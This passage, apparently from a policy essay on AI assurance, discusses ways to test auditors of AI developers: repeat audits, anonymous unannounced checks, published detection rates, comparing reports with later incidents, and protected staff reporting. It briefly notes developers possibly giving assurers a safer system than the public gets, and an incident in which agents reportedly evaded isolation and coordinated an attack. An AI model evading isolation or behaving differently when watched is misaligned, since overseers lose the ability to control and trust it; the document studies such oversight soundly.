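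This works only if a fault found by one assurer is no more likely to be found by the other. Two assurers using the same checklist would tend to find the same faults, so the estimate of how many remain would be too low. Brundage and colleagues propose using several teams with "no shared dependencies" at AAL-4, which would help.

A full second audit could double the cost. Repeating a random fifth of the work, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, would be cheaper, but the second assurer would still need time to learn how the company works. If two firms regularly checked each other, both would have a reason to be lenient.

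New York's Comptroller rechecked AI hiring audit documents that the city's own department had reviewed. The Comptroller's staff found far more potential problems than the department had, but they did not repeat the bias tests. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute both examined Claude Opus 4.6, but they did different work, so comparing their reports can't show how much either missed.

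### Unannounced checks

An unannounced check can reveal whether a developer behaves differently when it expects to be checked. Suppose the safeguards block 99.2% of requests from the assurer's known account but 96% of a comparable random sample of requests from anonymous accounts. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the developer may be giving the assurer a safer system.

Anonymous requests cost little to send, but the developer may ban accounts that repeatedly ask for help with weapons. The assurer would need to get the developer's general permission in advance without revealing which accounts it will use or when. Surprise visits to offices and data centres are more disruptive and raise security concerns. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, a level they consider infeasible today. An assurer could, however, already test the public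 system anonymously.

Unannounced visits become a ritual if they happen every March, or if someone leaks the schedule, as happened with the PCAOB's inspections. Surprise also doesn't help if inspectors look for the wrong thing. Rae and Alexander describe an Australian home-insulation programme whose auditors were looking for fraud, relied mainly on paperwork, and initially inspected fewer than 1% of installations. Four people died on the programme's projects between October 2009 and February 2010, and all four deaths involved poor training and supervision.

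### Published failure rates

An overseer could publish each assurer's detection rate, the number of planted faults it is based on, and the number of false alarms. This would help developers find a demanding assurer if they want one, and make it harder for a lenient assurer to claim to be rigorous.

Publishing results takes little effort once the tests are done, but small samples could mislead readers. An assurer that finds 16 of 20 planted faults looks better than one that finds 14. But the 95% confidence interval for the first assurer's detection rate runs from about 56% to 94% and overlaps heavily with the second's, so a ranking based on such results would mostly reflect luck.

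Publishing the share of unfavourable conclusions is easier than publishing detection rates, and KPMG has done this for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. But those figures don't show how many faults the auditors missed. An assurer could also raise its share by failing developers over trivial matters, such as a missing signature. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Adding detection rates would make the tracker much more informative.

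### Comparing reports with later incidents

Overseers can also check whether old reports warned of later failures. In company auditing, the Audit Reform Lab found that three in four audit reports on companies that then went bankrupt did not warn that the company might fail. EY warned about only 20% of its clients that collapsed. These figures don't show how often auditors warned about companies that survived, and some companies fail for reasons an auditor could not have foreseen.

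For AI, a reviewer could start with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and ask whether any outside report had warned that agents might evade isolation and coordinate an attack, and whether an assurer could reasonably have noticed the danger. One report to check is METR's assessment of AI agents used inside four companies, including OpenAI. It covered a period that ended about four months before the attack. Brundage and colleagues compared their proposed risk categories with recorded incidents, which tested what audits should cover but not whether completed audits were accurate.

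The comparison needs little more than an archive and some experts' time, though it may take years to produce results. It works poorly for rare disasters, and it depends on someone recording the incidents. Before Columbia's last flight, a NASA report put the chance of foam coming off a particular area of the shuttle's fuel tank at 1%. The calculation left out several known losses and treated flights with no record of a loss as flights without a loss. Investigators later estimated the chance at 10%.

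Assurers could make the comparison meaningless by writing reports that no incident could contradict, such as "We identified opportunities to strengthen safeguards." A report that gives a block rate, a model version and an expiry date is much easier to contradict.

### Protected reporting by staff

Employees may know about things assurers did not see, such as a failed test missing from the logs or a safer version of the system prepared for the assessment. An overseer can also use their reports to decide where to send a second assurer. Someone has to investigate each report, including mistaken or malicious ones, while protecting the employee's identity and the company's legitimate secrets.

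Several of these arrangements exist or are on the way in AI. California's AB 1405 will protect auditors' employees who report misconduct, and Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for people who reveal hidden computing hardware. However, legal protection may not be enough. Engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia told investigators they had feared that colleagues and managers would ridicule them for raising contrary views about safety. An AI engineer who delays a launch might have the same fear even if nobody can dismiss her for it.

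Companies can also set up a reporting line that nobody trusts and treat the lack of reports as good news. An overseer could check whether the line works by submitting a test report and seeing who receives it and what they do. New York's Comptroller did something similar with test calls to the city's hotline.
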